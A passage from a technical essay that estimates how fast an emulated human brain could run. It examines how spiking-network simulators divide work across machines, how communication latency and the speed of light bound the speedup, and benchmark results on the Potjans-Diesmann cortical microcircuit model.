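| 87 | 89.4 | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| 116 | 124.6 | 13.8 | 9 |
| 174 | 295.1 | 13.0 | 22.6 |

Most of the factor of 22.6 comes from NEST getting slower as nodes were added. OACM's best run was about 5.5 times faster than NEST's fastest run, which used 58 nodes. Tripling the nodes made OACM only 1.4 times faster, and at 174 nodes it still took almost nine times as long as a living brain would.

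It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from running ahead, because OACM changes how messages travel too. It arranges the processes in a virtual grid, where each communicates directly only with those in its own row and column, and any other message takes two hops. With the 696 processes on 174 nodes, each process has about 50 direct partners instead of 695. Feng and colleagues did not test the changes separately, because the changes depend on one another, but they attribute most of the gain to less synchronisation.

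On a small model of one patch of cortex, OACM was slightly slower than CORTEX on one node and 1.1 times faster on two. With more nodes, messages arrived late more often, and the corrections cancelled the benefit. Nearly every process in that model communicates with every other. OACM worked better on the marmoset model, which has dense connections within areas and sparse ones between them. So the benefit depends on how the network is connected and where the program cuts it.

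### Can a brain be cut into cubes?

Karnofsky (2021) argues in *The Duplicator* that the ability to copy people instantly would make the world economy grow explosively. A commenter on the post doubted that there would be many copies, since it might be better to run a few minds very fast. The commenter suggested cutting a brain into small cubes and giving each cube its own machine, which would exchange data only with the machines for the six adjacent cubes. A million machines might then give a speedup of about 500,000, or even more than a million, because a small piece of brain makes better use of a machine's fast memory.

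The speculation about fast memory has some basis. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) finds that simulating spikes makes a processor fetch data from scattered places, so its cache, the small, fast memory next to the cores, helps little. Organising the fetches better cut simulation time by up to half. But a millionth of the middle-case brain still takes up 800 megabytes, more than most caches hold.

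One critic replied that communication between neurons is itself a serial bottleneck. Dividing a language model with 173 billion parameters among 173 billion processors would not make it 173 billion times faster, and a brain with a processor for every neuron would likewise spend almost all its time waiting for inputs. This is surely right for one processor per neuron, but a brain divided among a million machines would have about 86,000 neurons on each, and the critic didn't establish how much waiting there would be in that case.

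Another critic tried to quantify the problem. Any neuron can reach most others in a few connections, so each part of the brain may need data from most of the rest at every "tick". In the critic's example, running a brain at normal speed takes 10 units of computation and 1 unit of data per second, and a node can supply 10 units of each. One node can just about run the brain. Two nodes can run it at double speed, but each needs all the data in half the time, so the total traffic rises to 4 units. According to the critic, adding nodes brings no benefit after a threefold speedup.

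That limit does not follow from the numbers as stated. At *k* times normal speed on *k* nodes, each node needs *k* units of data per second, so together they need *k*². If each node has its own 10 units of bandwidth, the limit is *k* = 10. The limit is about three only if all the nodes share a single pool of 10 units, because 3² is 9 and 4² is 16. The critic admitted making up the numbers and wanted to illustrate that some requirements grow faster than others.

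The principle holds when every node needs all the data, as it did in the older version of NEST. It describes a large machine poorly, because each node there needs only part of the data. In the middle case, each neuron has about 1,160 synapses. If these were spread at random over 100 nodes, practically every neuron would have a target on every node. With 1,000 nodes, each node would need the spikes of 69% of all neurons. With LineShine's 22,680 nodes, that share would fall to 5%, and with a million nodes to about 0.1%.

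Five bytes are enough to identify one neuron among 86 billion, so the middle-case brain's spikes total about 430 gigabytes per second. A LineShine node can't receive that much, but it can easily receive 5% of it, or about 22 gigabytes per second. Once there are many more nodes than synapses per neuron, doubling both the number of nodes and the speed leaves the data per node about the same, so the quadratic growth stops even with the worst possible wiring.

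The remaining difficulty is how many others each node must communicate with. With random wiring on LineShine, every spike would have to go to about 1,130 nodes, and each node, because it holds millions of neurons, would have to send messages to all the others. Most of these messages would be small, so the time they take would depend mainly on latency.

### Surface against volume

The reader who proposed the cubes disputed the claim that each part needs the whole brain. The brain's signals travel at only tens of metres per second, and a signal from a distant region has to pass through the space in between, so everything a cube needs must enter through one of its six faces. The critic who had calculated the threefold limit accepted that this would reduce the traffic, but pointed out that a cube's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume.

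The computation in a cube grows with its volume, because that determines how many neurons it contains. The traffic grows with its surface, at least as long as most connections are much shorter than the cube. For a brain of volume *V* in *n* cubes,

surface of each cube = 6 × (*V*/*n*)^(2/3)

With a thousand times as many cubes, each has a thousandth of the neurons but a hundredth of the surface. Here are the figures for a brain of 1.2 litres with its neurons spread evenly, which real neurons are not:

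| Cubes | Side (mm) | Neurons in each | Surface of each (mm²) | Surface of all cubes (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 86 million | 680 | 0.68 |
| 1 million | 1.06 | 86,000 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.106 | 86 | 0.068 | 68 |

Going from a thousand cubes to a million increases the total traffic tenfold for each second of brain time. If the mind also ran a thousand times faster, each machine would have to send and receive ten times as much data per second. This increase is much smaller than in the threefold-limit argument, but at some point the links between machines will be the limit, however fast the processors are. The growth ends when practically every connection crosses a face, as it presumably would in cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, and by then the cubes are no better than random wiring.

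Dividing the brain among machines by location does not lengthen the shortest delay on the connections between them. Two neurons on either side of a boundary may be almost touching, so some of the brain's fastest connections will run between machines.

### What long fibres do to the cubes

Many neurons send fibres to distant parts of the brain. If each machine can send data only to its six neighbours, a spike that travels 10 centimetres must pass through about 94 of the million cubes. The extra traffic is manageable because each cube's relayed traffic shrinks at the same rate as its surface area. Smaller cubes mean more relays for each spike, but each cube also sends fewer spikes.

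Time is a bigger problem. At LineShine's latency of 1.07 microseconds per hop, 94 relays take about 100 microseconds. The real fibre takes perhaps 10 milliseconds, so the relays are fast enough for a brain running at normal speed. At 100 times normal speed, they would use up the fibre's entire delay.

A speedup of 500,000 would probably require more than that. This figure is relative to a single machine, so it must be converted for comparison with a living brain. One of the graphics cards from the inventory, if it had enough memory, would take about 800 seconds to read the data for one second of brain activity. A system 500,000 times faster would run the mind at 625 times normal speed. The 10 milliseconds would then pass in 16 microseconds, and the relays would be about six times too slow. A delay of 1 millisecond between neighbouring cubes would shrink to 1.6 microseconds, which is just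 longer than one hop.

Computer networks don't need to relay messages from cube to cube, because switches can carry a message across the machine in a few hops. But then each cube has many more than six partners, and the simple picture that made the brain look easy to divide no longer applies. The reader who proposed that picture became less sure of the conclusion for a different reason, after learning how many processing units existing chips already contain.

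### Keeping strongly connected neurons together

The most common way to divide a network ignores the neurons' locations and assigns them to processes in turn, so that each process gets an equal share of every population. This balances the work very well, because a burst of activity in one region is spread over all the processes. It also spreads connections across all the processes, much as random wiring would.

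*A real-time simulation of the human brain*, an undated outline, describes a machine with 100,000 nodes and a million neurons on each. If each neuron spikes 10 times per second, the outline estimates about a gigabit per second of traffic per node, which it calls quite manageable. But this estimate counts each spike roughly once. If every spike had to go to a thousand nodes separately, the traffic would be a terabit per second per node, so the outline concludes that the design would have to exploit locality.

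MONET comes closest to the cubes. It cuts a model of the cortex, which is a thin sheet, into tiles. With a thousand times as many tiles, each has a thousandth of the area, and so of the neurons, but about a thirtieth of the perimeter. Traffic per tile therefore falls even more slowly than it does for cubes.

Other programs use the wiring to decide where to cut. One earlier method described in OACM, hypergraph partitioning, treats each neuron and all its targets as one group and looks for a division that splits as few groups as possible. Its advantage is that it counts the messages a computer has to send. If a neuron has 1,000 targets on three other processes, a spike takes three messages, since each process can pass it on to its own neurons. Du (2022), in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, reports that a partitioning algorithm combined with two-level routing significantly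 improved communication in a model with 10 billion neurons on 2,000 graphics processors. According to OACM's summary, this approach puts neurons with heavy traffic between them on the same processor, and groups processors by the same rule.

OACM divides the brain by area because connections within an area are orders of magnitude denser than those between areas. It assigns more processes to areas with more work and places each area's processes close together in the computer so that messages between them are quick. This division makes the traffic between processes very uneven. In that case, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), it is better for processes to send messages directly to those that need them than to use an exchange among all processes.

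The drawback is that work is harder to balance. If one area becomes very active, the few processes that hold it fall behind and the others wait for them. The best division is therefore a compromise between reducing traffic and spreading work equally. Because activity changes from moment to moment, no fixed division can be ideal all the time.

Cutting between areas has a second advantage if each area fits on one node. The short delays then stay within the node, and the nodes need to exchange spikes only as often as the longer delays between areas require. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* suggests using this for models with suitably long delays. But keeping each area on one node conflicts with adding processors to speed up a single mind. The marmoset model had 116 areas and ran on up to 696 processes, an average of six per area. Its cuts therefore already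 went through the areas, where the connections are densest and the delays shortest, and each further processor adds another such cut.

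## Calculating the top speed of one mind

When operators add processors to a mind of fixed size, each processor has less to calculate, but they still have to exchange spikes. Eventually the exchange takes longer than the calculation. The top speed is the speed the mind would reach if the calculation took no time.

### A formula for the running time

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, wanted to simulate learning, which can take hours or days of brain time, so speed mattered more to them than size. They modelled the running time on *n* processors as

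T = a/n + b⌈log₂ n⌉ + c(n−1)/n

The first term is the calculation. One processor would need the time *a* for all of it, and *n* processors share it equally.

The second term is latency. In their program, every processor must receive the spikes of all the others. In the first round, processors exchange spikes in pairs, then each pair exchanges with another pair, and so on. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded up, so eight processors need three rounds and a thousand need ten. Each round adds the time *b*.

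The third term is the data transfer itself. Each processor already has its own spikes and must receive the rest, which is (n−1)/n of the total.

The table shows how the terms change for invented values of a = 10, b = 0.01 and c = 0.05 seconds per second of brain time.

| Processors | Calculation | Latency | Transfer | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
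| 256 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 65,536 | 0.0002 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

As processors are added, only the calculation time approaches zero. The transfer time levels off at *c*, like the undivided part in Amdahl's law, and the latency keeps growing. In this example, the simulation is fastest on 512 processors. Some programs pass the spikes around a ring instead, which takes n−1 rounds, so the latency grows much faster.

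### The boundary in 2014

Zenke and Gerstner compared Auryn, a program they had written to simulate networks that learn, with three established simulators, NEST, Brian and Neuron. Their networks had 4,000 to 25,000 neurons, and the largest had 34 million synapses. They used four ordinary servers with 16 cores each, connected by Ethernet. The shortest delay between neurons was 0.8 milliseconds, so the processes had to exchange spikes every eight time steps.

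Auryn could run the smallest network faster than real time on a single core. Using more cores of the same server made the simulations about ten times faster, until the gains stopped at 12 cores. Across all four servers, however, Auryn became slower with each increase in cores because communication took most of the time. The other simulators still gained from more cores because they had more calculation left to divide, but they never caught up with Auryn. When Zenke and Gerstner varied the delay between 0.2 and 20 milliseconds, longer delays let Auryn benefit from more cores, as one would expect if the number of exchanges was limiting its speed.

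The 25,000-neuron network never ran more than about five times faster than real time. Zenke and Gerstner concluded that communication would limit any such simulation on this kind of hardware to around ten times real time, however many computers it used. At that speed, 0.8 milliseconds of brain time pass in 80 microseconds, so one exchange must have taken roughly that long. This is about 75 times the latency of a single hop on LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim. The limit came from the Ethernet of the time, and Zenke and Gerstner expected newer Ethernet to cut the latency by a factor of five to ten. They also found that delivering spikes within each server stopped getting faster, probably because of limited memory bandwidth.

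### Dividing the delay by the cost of an exchange

The same reasoning gives a limit for any machine. With a shortest delay of 1 millisecond between pieces, a second of brain time takes 1,000 exchanges, and the simulation can't finish that second before it has finished them. Therefore

top speed = shortest delay between pieces ÷ wall-clock cost of one exchange

Suppose a network has LineShine's latency of 1.07 microseconds per hop and an exchange takes three hops, or 3.21 microseconds. With a delay of 1 millisecond, the mind could run at most about 310 times faster than a living brain. With a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the limit is about 31 times. Neither figure includes the time needed for arithmetic, so a real simulation would be slower.

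The number of neurons does not appear in the rule. A mouse brain and a human brain would have the same top speed if they had the same shortest delay and their exchanges took the same time. However, a larger brain needs a larger machine, which tends to make exchanges slower.

Sending messages while the processors calculate, as MONET and CerebroSim do, helps a simulation get closer to the limit but doesn't raise it, because a spike must still arrive before the step at which it affects the receiving neuron. Optimistic programs such as OACM don't wait for the spike, so they can exceed the limit for a while. They keep the gain only if late spikes seldom change what the receiving neurons do.

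In *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (2020), Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues applied nearly the same rule to a proposed machine for simulating a billion neurons. It would have a million nodes and run at 100 times real time, which leaves one microsecond to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. If the nodes were connected only to their neighbours, like the cubes in the earlier proposal, a spike on one of the brain's fastest fibres would have to cross about 50 nodes in one step. Each hop would then have to take less than 20 nanoseconds, but Kauth and colleagues put the practical minimum at about 100.

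Kauth and colleagues therefore added links to nodes 3, 11 and 31 places away, which reduced the number of hops needed per step to two. At 100 nanoseconds per hop, each 0.1-millisecond step takes at least 200 nanoseconds, so the limit is 500 times real time. Half a microsecond of calculation per step lowers this to about 140. When they also included the cables' limited bandwidth in their simulation, the machine reached 81 times real time, and it needed 28% more bandwidth to reach 100. So even in a design made for speed, the mind would run at a fifth or less of the speed that latency alone allows.

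### What an exchange really costs

Three hops per exchange is an optimistic assumption for a large machine. If all 22,680 of LineShine's nodes exchanged spikes in rounds, as in Zenke and Gerstner's formula, they would need 15 rounds. Even at one hop per round, the exchange would take 16 microseconds, lowering the limits from 310 and 31 to about 62 and 6.

Sending each message directly avoids the rounds, but the average CerebroSim process has spikes for about 19,000 others. If a processor took a tenth of a microsecond to send each message, sending 19,000 would take 1.9 milliseconds, and a simulation that had to do this for every millisecond of brain time would run slower than a living brain.

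The INC-3000, an experimental IBM machine built from reprogrammable chips, shows how synchronising hundreds of nodes slows a simulation. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, used 305 of its nodes to simulate a patch of cortex. After each step, every node sent a signal to a master node, which signalled them all to continue once it had received the last one. A single hop between nodes took about 1 microsecond, but the full synchronisation took 18. Since each step covered 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, synchronisation alone limited the machine to 5.6 times real time, and it achieved about 4.

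In *neuroAIx-Framework*, Kauth and colleagues describe a cluster of 35 boards in which each board waits only for the boards it is directly connected to. A message between two boards took about 0.8 microseconds, eight times the minimum they had assumed in 2020. On 25 of the boards, a step in which no neuron fired took about 2.9 microseconds, which implies a limit of about 34 times real time. The full cluster ran at 34 times real time when it simulated only 77 neurons. A single board, which had no others to wait for, ran the same 77 neurons faster, at 124 times real time.

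In a Heidelberg dissertation, Thommes measured a latency of 1.6 to 2.3 microseconds between neurons on separate chips. Most of that time was spent getting the spike from the chip into the network and back out at the other end, and each extra hop would add only about 75 nanoseconds. On such a machine, tripling the latency of a one-hop route would overestimate the latency of a three-hop route, and engineers would reduce latency more by improving the connections between chips and network than by shortening routes.

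On conventional supercomputers, processes may spend more time waiting for one another than for messages. In *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026) timed a model of the macaque's visual cortex and found that the communication phase lasted much longer than the messages required. Most of that phase was spent waiting for the slowest node. Some nodes have more spikes to process than others in any step, and adding nodes makes it more likely that at least one will be late. Zenke and Gerstner had looked for this effect on their four servers, where the slow Ethernet mattered more.

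Lober and colleagues reduced the time nodes spend waiting for each other by dividing the network along the boundaries between brain areas. In their example, the shortest signal delay is 0.1 milliseconds within areas but 1 millisecond between them, so the whole machine needs to synchronise only a tenth as often. Less frequent synchronisation also evens out the differences between nodes. If the time a node takes varies randomly and independently from step to step, ten steps take ten times as long as one on average, but their total time varies only about three times as much.

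The short delays remain a problem if an area is too big for one node. The cortex has around a hundred areas, and if each held a hundredth of the middle-case brain, it would take up 8 terabytes. Nodes sharing an area would have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Even if they were only one hop apart, the area's speed would be limited to 0.1 milliseconds ÷ 1.07 microseconds, or about 93 times real time. The less frequent exchanges between areas would allow 310 times real time, but the mind can run no faster than its areas.

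### Végh's argument from Amdahl's law

Végh (2019) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* that simulators built from present kinds of processors "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", least of all in real time.

The maximum speedup from parallel hardware is one divided by the share of the work not done in parallel. Végh includes everything except useful parallel work in this share, even time spent waiting. Even an ideal program has to start its processes and bring them together at the end, which takes at least two processor clock cycles. According to Végh, a brain simulator also has a second, far slower clock. Its time step, which Végh takes to be 1 millisecond, is a million times longer than a one-nanosecond processor cycle, and no neuron can start the next step until this clock ticks. In a 10-second run, one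 tick is a ten-thousandth of the total, so parallel hardware could never make the simulation more than about 10,000 times faster than a single processor.

This would limit the speed of a mind only if the undivided share were fixed, and it isn't. Végh acknowledges that the share depends on the length of the run and puts it at one ten-millionth for runs of several hours, which raises the maximum speedup to 10 million. In an estimate for supercomputers, Végh assumes a processor that performs 100 billion operations per second. With that processor, a speedup of 10,000 would give 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would run the middle-case brain about five times slower than real time. A speedup of 10 million would run it about 190 times faster than real time. The only difference between the two cases is how long the program runs. Overhead that occurs once per run matters less in a longer run, but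 the exchanges that actually limit speed recur throughout.

Another error in the argument is to equate model time with wall-clock time. A step that covers 1 millisecond of brain activity need not take 1 millisecond to compute. Machines designed to run exactly in real time may start each step on a fixed schedule, but other simulators start the next step as soon as the spikes have arrived. The INC-3000 works this way. Heittmann and colleagues estimate that it is at least 1.75 times faster than it would be on a fixed schedule, because a fixed schedule would have to allow for the slowest step.

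Végh's second candidate for the undivided work is the time processors take to switch between tasks. From measurements of one NEST simulation, Végh attributes about 10% of the running time to switching and concludes that 10% of the work is undivided, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 10. But all the cores can switch tasks at the same time, so switching slows each core and need not hold up the others. The 204-million-synapse network from 2013 ran 41 times faster on 128 cores than on one, which would have been impossible if 10% of the work were undivided.

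Végh's conclusion combines a claim about size with a claim about speed. Gustafson's reply to Amdahl is an objection to the claim about size. A larger brain adds work that processors can divide, so the undivided share shrinks if synchronisation time grows more slowly than that work. CerebroSim has since simulated 86 billion neurons on conventional processors. Its weights are fixed, so Végh could reply that simulating a whole brain was supposed to include studying plasticity, learning and development. That objection would be largely about speed, because the difficulty with learning that Végh emphasises is that it unfolds over hours or days.

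Végh is right that each added processor increases speed by less than the last. But communication can keep up with real time fairly easily. Even when the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, real time allows 100 microseconds for each exchange, and the three-hop exchange takes 3.21 microseconds. Whether a whole brain can run in real time therefore depends on how long the other steps take, such as calculation, memory access and waiting for slow nodes.

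Végh cites analog simulators as indirect evidence that the clock is the cause. Their circuits behave like neurons directly and can run thousands of times faster than biology. They have no time steps, but communication still takes time. BrainScaleS-2, one such simulator, runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, according to EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) reports that a spike takes up to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another, which is equivalent to 1.3 milliseconds in the simulated network. The circuits keep running in the meantime, so if the real connection had a delay of 0.5 milliseconds, the spike would arrive late and the simulation would differ slightly from the intended brain.

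### How fast physics allows a mind to run

Better networks can make exchanges faster, but no signal travels faster than light. Végh considers a stadium-sized supercomputer with cables about 100 metres long. At half the speed of light, a signal takes 0.67 microseconds to cover that distance. With a simulated delay of 1 millisecond, a mind could then run at no more than 1,500 times real time, even if switches and processors added no delay. The three-hop network is already within a factor of five of this limit, so a much faster mind would need a smaller machine.

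In *Scales*, a book chapter on how fast emulated minds could run, the economist Robin Hanson considers an emulation whose hardware is the size of a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delays limit the emulation's speed, this ratio is the maximum speedup. The lower figure is safer for a whole mind, because the hardware has to keep up with even the fastest fibres. A speedup of 300 million would be possible only if every fibre carried signals at 0.5 metres per second.

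Hanson also estimates how long the calculations would take. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching times to work out when a neuron fires, it would run about a million times faster than the brain. Hanson considers such speeds feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

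Hanson's estimate that a machine might run a mind at a million times real time assumes hardware very unlike LineShine. At that speed, 1 millisecond of brain time lasts one nanosecond, which is a single cycle of a one-gigahertz processor and about a thousandth of the time one hop takes on LineShine. In a step of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, Hanson's fastest circuits could switch only 67 times. A multiplication takes dozens of switchings in a row, so each neuron would need its own circuits, with its synapses stored right beside them. Nobody could reach this speed by buying more of today's processors.

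Sandberg points out more generally that very fast minds must be very small, because the faster a mind runs, the less time a signal has to get from one part to another. The table gives the farthest a signal can travel at half the speed of light without arriving late, for a delay of 1 millisecond and for the 10 milliseconds that a long fibre might take.

| Speed relative to a living brain | Distance for a 1 ms delay | Distance for a 10 ms delay |
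|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 m | 1.5 km |
| 1 million | 15 cm | 1.5 m |
| 1 billion | 0.15 mm | 1.5 mm |

At a thousand times real time, the hardware emulating a mind could still fill a large hall. At a billion times, the hardware for parts of the brain that are 10 centimetres apart would have to be within 1.5 millimetres of each other. If the whole emulation had to fit in a cube 1.5 millimetres wide, each of its 100 trillion synapses would have a space about 32 nanometres across for its memory, wiring and share of the cooling.

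Sandberg's point holds however quickly the hardware calculates, but it depends on the mind's parts communicating as promptly, in the mind's subjective time, as they do in a brain. An emulation has to meet that condition because changing the delays changes which spikes arrive together. An artificial mind could be both large and fast if its designers let distant parts work independently for longer between messages and it could still think well that way.

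## Testing the speed estimate on a square millimetre of cortex

Testing these limits against real machines requires a single network that many groups have run on different hardware. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published such a network in 2014. It models the cortex under one square millimetre of surface with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, which makes it slightly smaller than one of the million cubes in the earlier proposal.

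The model has four layers of cortex. Each contains a group of excitatory neurons, whose spikes raise other neurons' voltages, and a group of inhibitory neurons, whose spikes lower them. Neurons are connected at random, with a fixed probability for each pair of groups. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) lists average delays of 1.5 milliseconds for excitatory synapses and 0.75 milliseconds for inhibitory ones. The delays vary, and the shortest last only one time step of 0.1 milliseconds.

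In ten seconds of model time, the network produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. Each neuron therefore fires about three times per second on average, and each spike reaches about 3,900 synapses. This is about ten times as many synaptic events per neuron as in the inventory's middle case.

### Why this network became the common test

The model includes every neuron and local synapse in its patch of cortex. Heittmann and colleagues describe it as the smallest network that can have both a realistic local connection probability, about one in ten, and a realistic number of synapses per neuron, around 10,000. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the same probability would give each neuron only 1,000 synapses. Modellers can compensate with stronger synapses or more connections. This may preserve the average activity, but it changes the correlations between neurons, and plasticity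 depends on those correlations.

Networks larger than this one are less densely connected, because neurons farther apart are less likely to be connected. Beyond this size, the memory needed grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Heittmann and colleagues conclude that larger networks should be easier to simulate. That is plausible for the work per neuron, but a larger network also needs more machines, which have to wait for one another.

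NEST has included the model since 2015, and one group after another tried to run it faster, although no organisation ever declared it a standard. Plesser (2025), reporting on a workshop for the model's tenth anniversary, credits the model with driving the development of simulators for ordinary processors, graphics processors and brain-inspired hardware.

### The results so far

Senk and colleagues collected the results in their review, and the table lists some of them by year of publication. The energy figure is the electricity the machine used during the run, divided by the number of synaptic events.

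| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Original version | several minutes per second | – |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | 12 nodes with two processors each | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | One graphics processor | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | One graphics processor | 0.70 | – |
| 2022 | 2 nodes with two processors each | 0.53 | 0.48 |
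| 2022 | IBM's INC-3000 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |

At a factor of 0.05, simulating an hour of brain activity takes three minutes. This speed is most useful for research on learning. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, because researchers need the result of one before they know what to try next.

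neuroAIx still holds the record in the results table of the PD14 model documentation's *Performance benchmarking*. The closest competitor is probably Schoefmann, Finkbeiner and Kunkel (2025), in *Accelerated cortical microcircuit simulations on massively distributed memory*, who reached 15 times real time, a factor of about 0.07. They used AI chips from the company Graphcore, in the smallest configuration that could hold the model, and they expect to go faster if they store the weights less precisely. An analogue machine has run 10,000 times faster than real time, but only with a scaled-down version of the network.

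Other groups have tried to use less hardware. Lindqvist and Podobas fitted the whole model on one reprogrammable chip, which ran it about 25% faster than real time using only 0.021 microjoules per event. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) reached a real-time factor of 0.83 on two chips with a design that other groups can extend more easily.

Even the efficient machines use far more energy than a brain. At neuroAIx's 0.048 microjoules per event, simulating the middle-case brain's 100 trillion events per second at normal speed would take 4.8 megawatts, while a human brain uses roughly 20 watts. This assumes that each event would use as much energy in a much larger machine.

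### How the machines got faster

SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, consists of many small, low-power processors. Its designers intended it to run networks in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In 2018 the software distributed the network so badly that the machine had to run 20 times slower than real time. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), the poor distribution also explains much of the high energy use, because it spread the network thinly over the boards and kept them drawing power for 20 times as long as a real-time run would have.

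A year later the same type of chip ran the model in real time. According to Senk and colleagues, the SpiNNaker group divided the processing of incoming spikes among several cores, synchronised the cores better and used twice as many boards. They also adjusted the neurons' starting voltages, because so many neurons had been firing in the first step that the cores couldn't finish on time.

On ordinary processors, the factor fell from 2.5 to 0.53 with about the same number of cores. The 2018 run used 288 cores on 12 nodes, while *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* used 256 newer cores on two directly connected nodes, so far fewer messages had to cross between nodes. The newer processors also have much more cache per neuron, so each core can keep more of the voltages and pending inputs of its roughly 300 neurons in cache. The synapses still don't fit, because they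 take up about 2.4 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

The INC-3000 did not store the synapses. Its chips regenerated each neuron's connections from random seeds when needed, much as Izhikevich had done for a brain-sized network. The remaining data was small enough to sit next to the circuits that used it, so the chips hardly had to wait for memory. When Heittmann and colleagues tried more complicated neuron models, the simulation slowed by only a few percent, because communication between the nodes was the main limit.

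neuroAIx went back to storing every synapse, partly to leave room for plasticity. Its engineers reduced the communication time instead. They arranged the 35 boards in a grid of seven by five and linked each board directly to all the others in its row and column. A spike can then reach any board in at most two hops, and the boards don't need a master node to tell them when to continue.

### Five microseconds per step

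A real-time factor of 0.05 means each 0.1-millisecond step takes 5 microseconds to compute. neuroAIx's run with only 77 neurons took about 3 microseconds per step, nearly all of it overhead. The full network has a thousand times as many neurons but adds only 2 microseconds. In those 2 microseconds, the boards update all the neurons and process the spikes of the 25 or so that fire in a typical step.

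These measurements support the rule that divides the shortest delay by the cost of an exchange, provided that the cost is that of the whole exchange:

| | Limit from one hop | Limit from measured overhead | Speed achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| INC-3000 | 100 | 5.6 | 4 |
| neuroAIx | 125 | 34 | 20 |

All three columns give multiples of real time. Estimates based on the measured overhead are within a factor of two of the actual speed, but those based on the latency of a single hop are too high by a factor of 6 for neuroAIx and 25 for the INC-3000. Someone planning a machine for a fast mind could therefore greatly overestimate its speed by relying on the latency on a data sheet.

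Clusters of ordinary processors cannot match neuroAIx at present. Senk and colleagues remark that communication between nodes alone takes such a cluster more than 5 microseconds per step. Older versions of InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, needed about 5 microseconds to deliver a message, and modern versions need about 0.5, excluding any wait for slow nodes. A single graphics processor needs no such network, but starting its routines takes time. The program GeNN starts four routines in every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The total is at least 10 microseconds per step, which limits the speed to about ten times real time.

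Senk and colleagues suggest 100 times real time as the next goal, which would leave 1 microsecond per step. They think it is plausible for specialised machines with smaller transistors, but doubt that conventional processors will reach even ten times real time without much better algorithms. Their projection extends a trend in transistor size, so it holds only if communication also speeds up. SpiNNaker's successor has smaller transistors, but *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that the chip's software for spiking networks still keeps all synapses in on-chip memory, which limits network size.

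### What extra hardware buys

The results relevant to a mind of fixed size come from running the same network on more hardware of the same kind. The first two rows come from Senk and colleagues, and the last two from Al Hafiz and Podobas, who used a half-size version of the model.

| Hardware | Increase | Speed multiplied by | Energy per event multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, 2018 | 3 to 12 nodes | 1.9 | 1.7 |
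| Processors, 2022 | 1 to 2 nodes | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Processors, 2026 | 1 to 2 nodes | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Reprogrammable chips, 2026 | 1 to 2 chips | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Doubling the hardware from one node to two made the simulation only 1.2 to 1.4 times faster and used about one and a half times as much energy per event. The two nodes could instead have run two separate copies of the network, each nearly as fast as the single copy spread across both.

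The return is poor partly because of how neuroAIx handles spikes. Each board stores the synapses onto its own neurons, so a neuron's 3,900 outgoing synapses are spread over 35 boards, about 110 on each. Every spike goes to every board, and each board looks up its own short list of synapses. Every lookup begins with a wait, so many short lists take longer to read than one long list. *neuroAIx-Framework* therefore concludes that latency was the problem and that memory with more bandwidth would not have helped.

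### How far the test can be trusted

The synapses stay fixed in all these runs. Senk and colleagues expect plasticity to make simulations of this network slower than those in the table, and they think current simulators still can't handle it in larger models. Machines that store each weight could in principle change it, but the INC-3000 would need a different method.

The patch of cortex also receives very little real input from outside. About half of its neurons' synapses should carry signals from other parts of the brain. The model replaces these signals with random spikes or, in the neuroAIx run, with a constant current. In a whole brain, the signals would be spikes from other machines, so each board would have roughly twice as many synaptic events to process and would have to wait for more machines.

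It is unclear how well the speed would hold up in a larger network. The model has about a millionth as many neurons as the human brain. When the neuroAIx group enlarged the network in step with the cluster, from 8 boards to 30, the speed fell only slightly and stayed near 20 times real time. Thirty boards are too few to show how a large machine would behave, and the traffic per board grows with the network because every board receives every spike. In Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022), an interview about the INC-3000, the researchers expected to lose their record speed with networks of several million neurons. Conventional supercomputers ran such networks about 30 times slower than real time.

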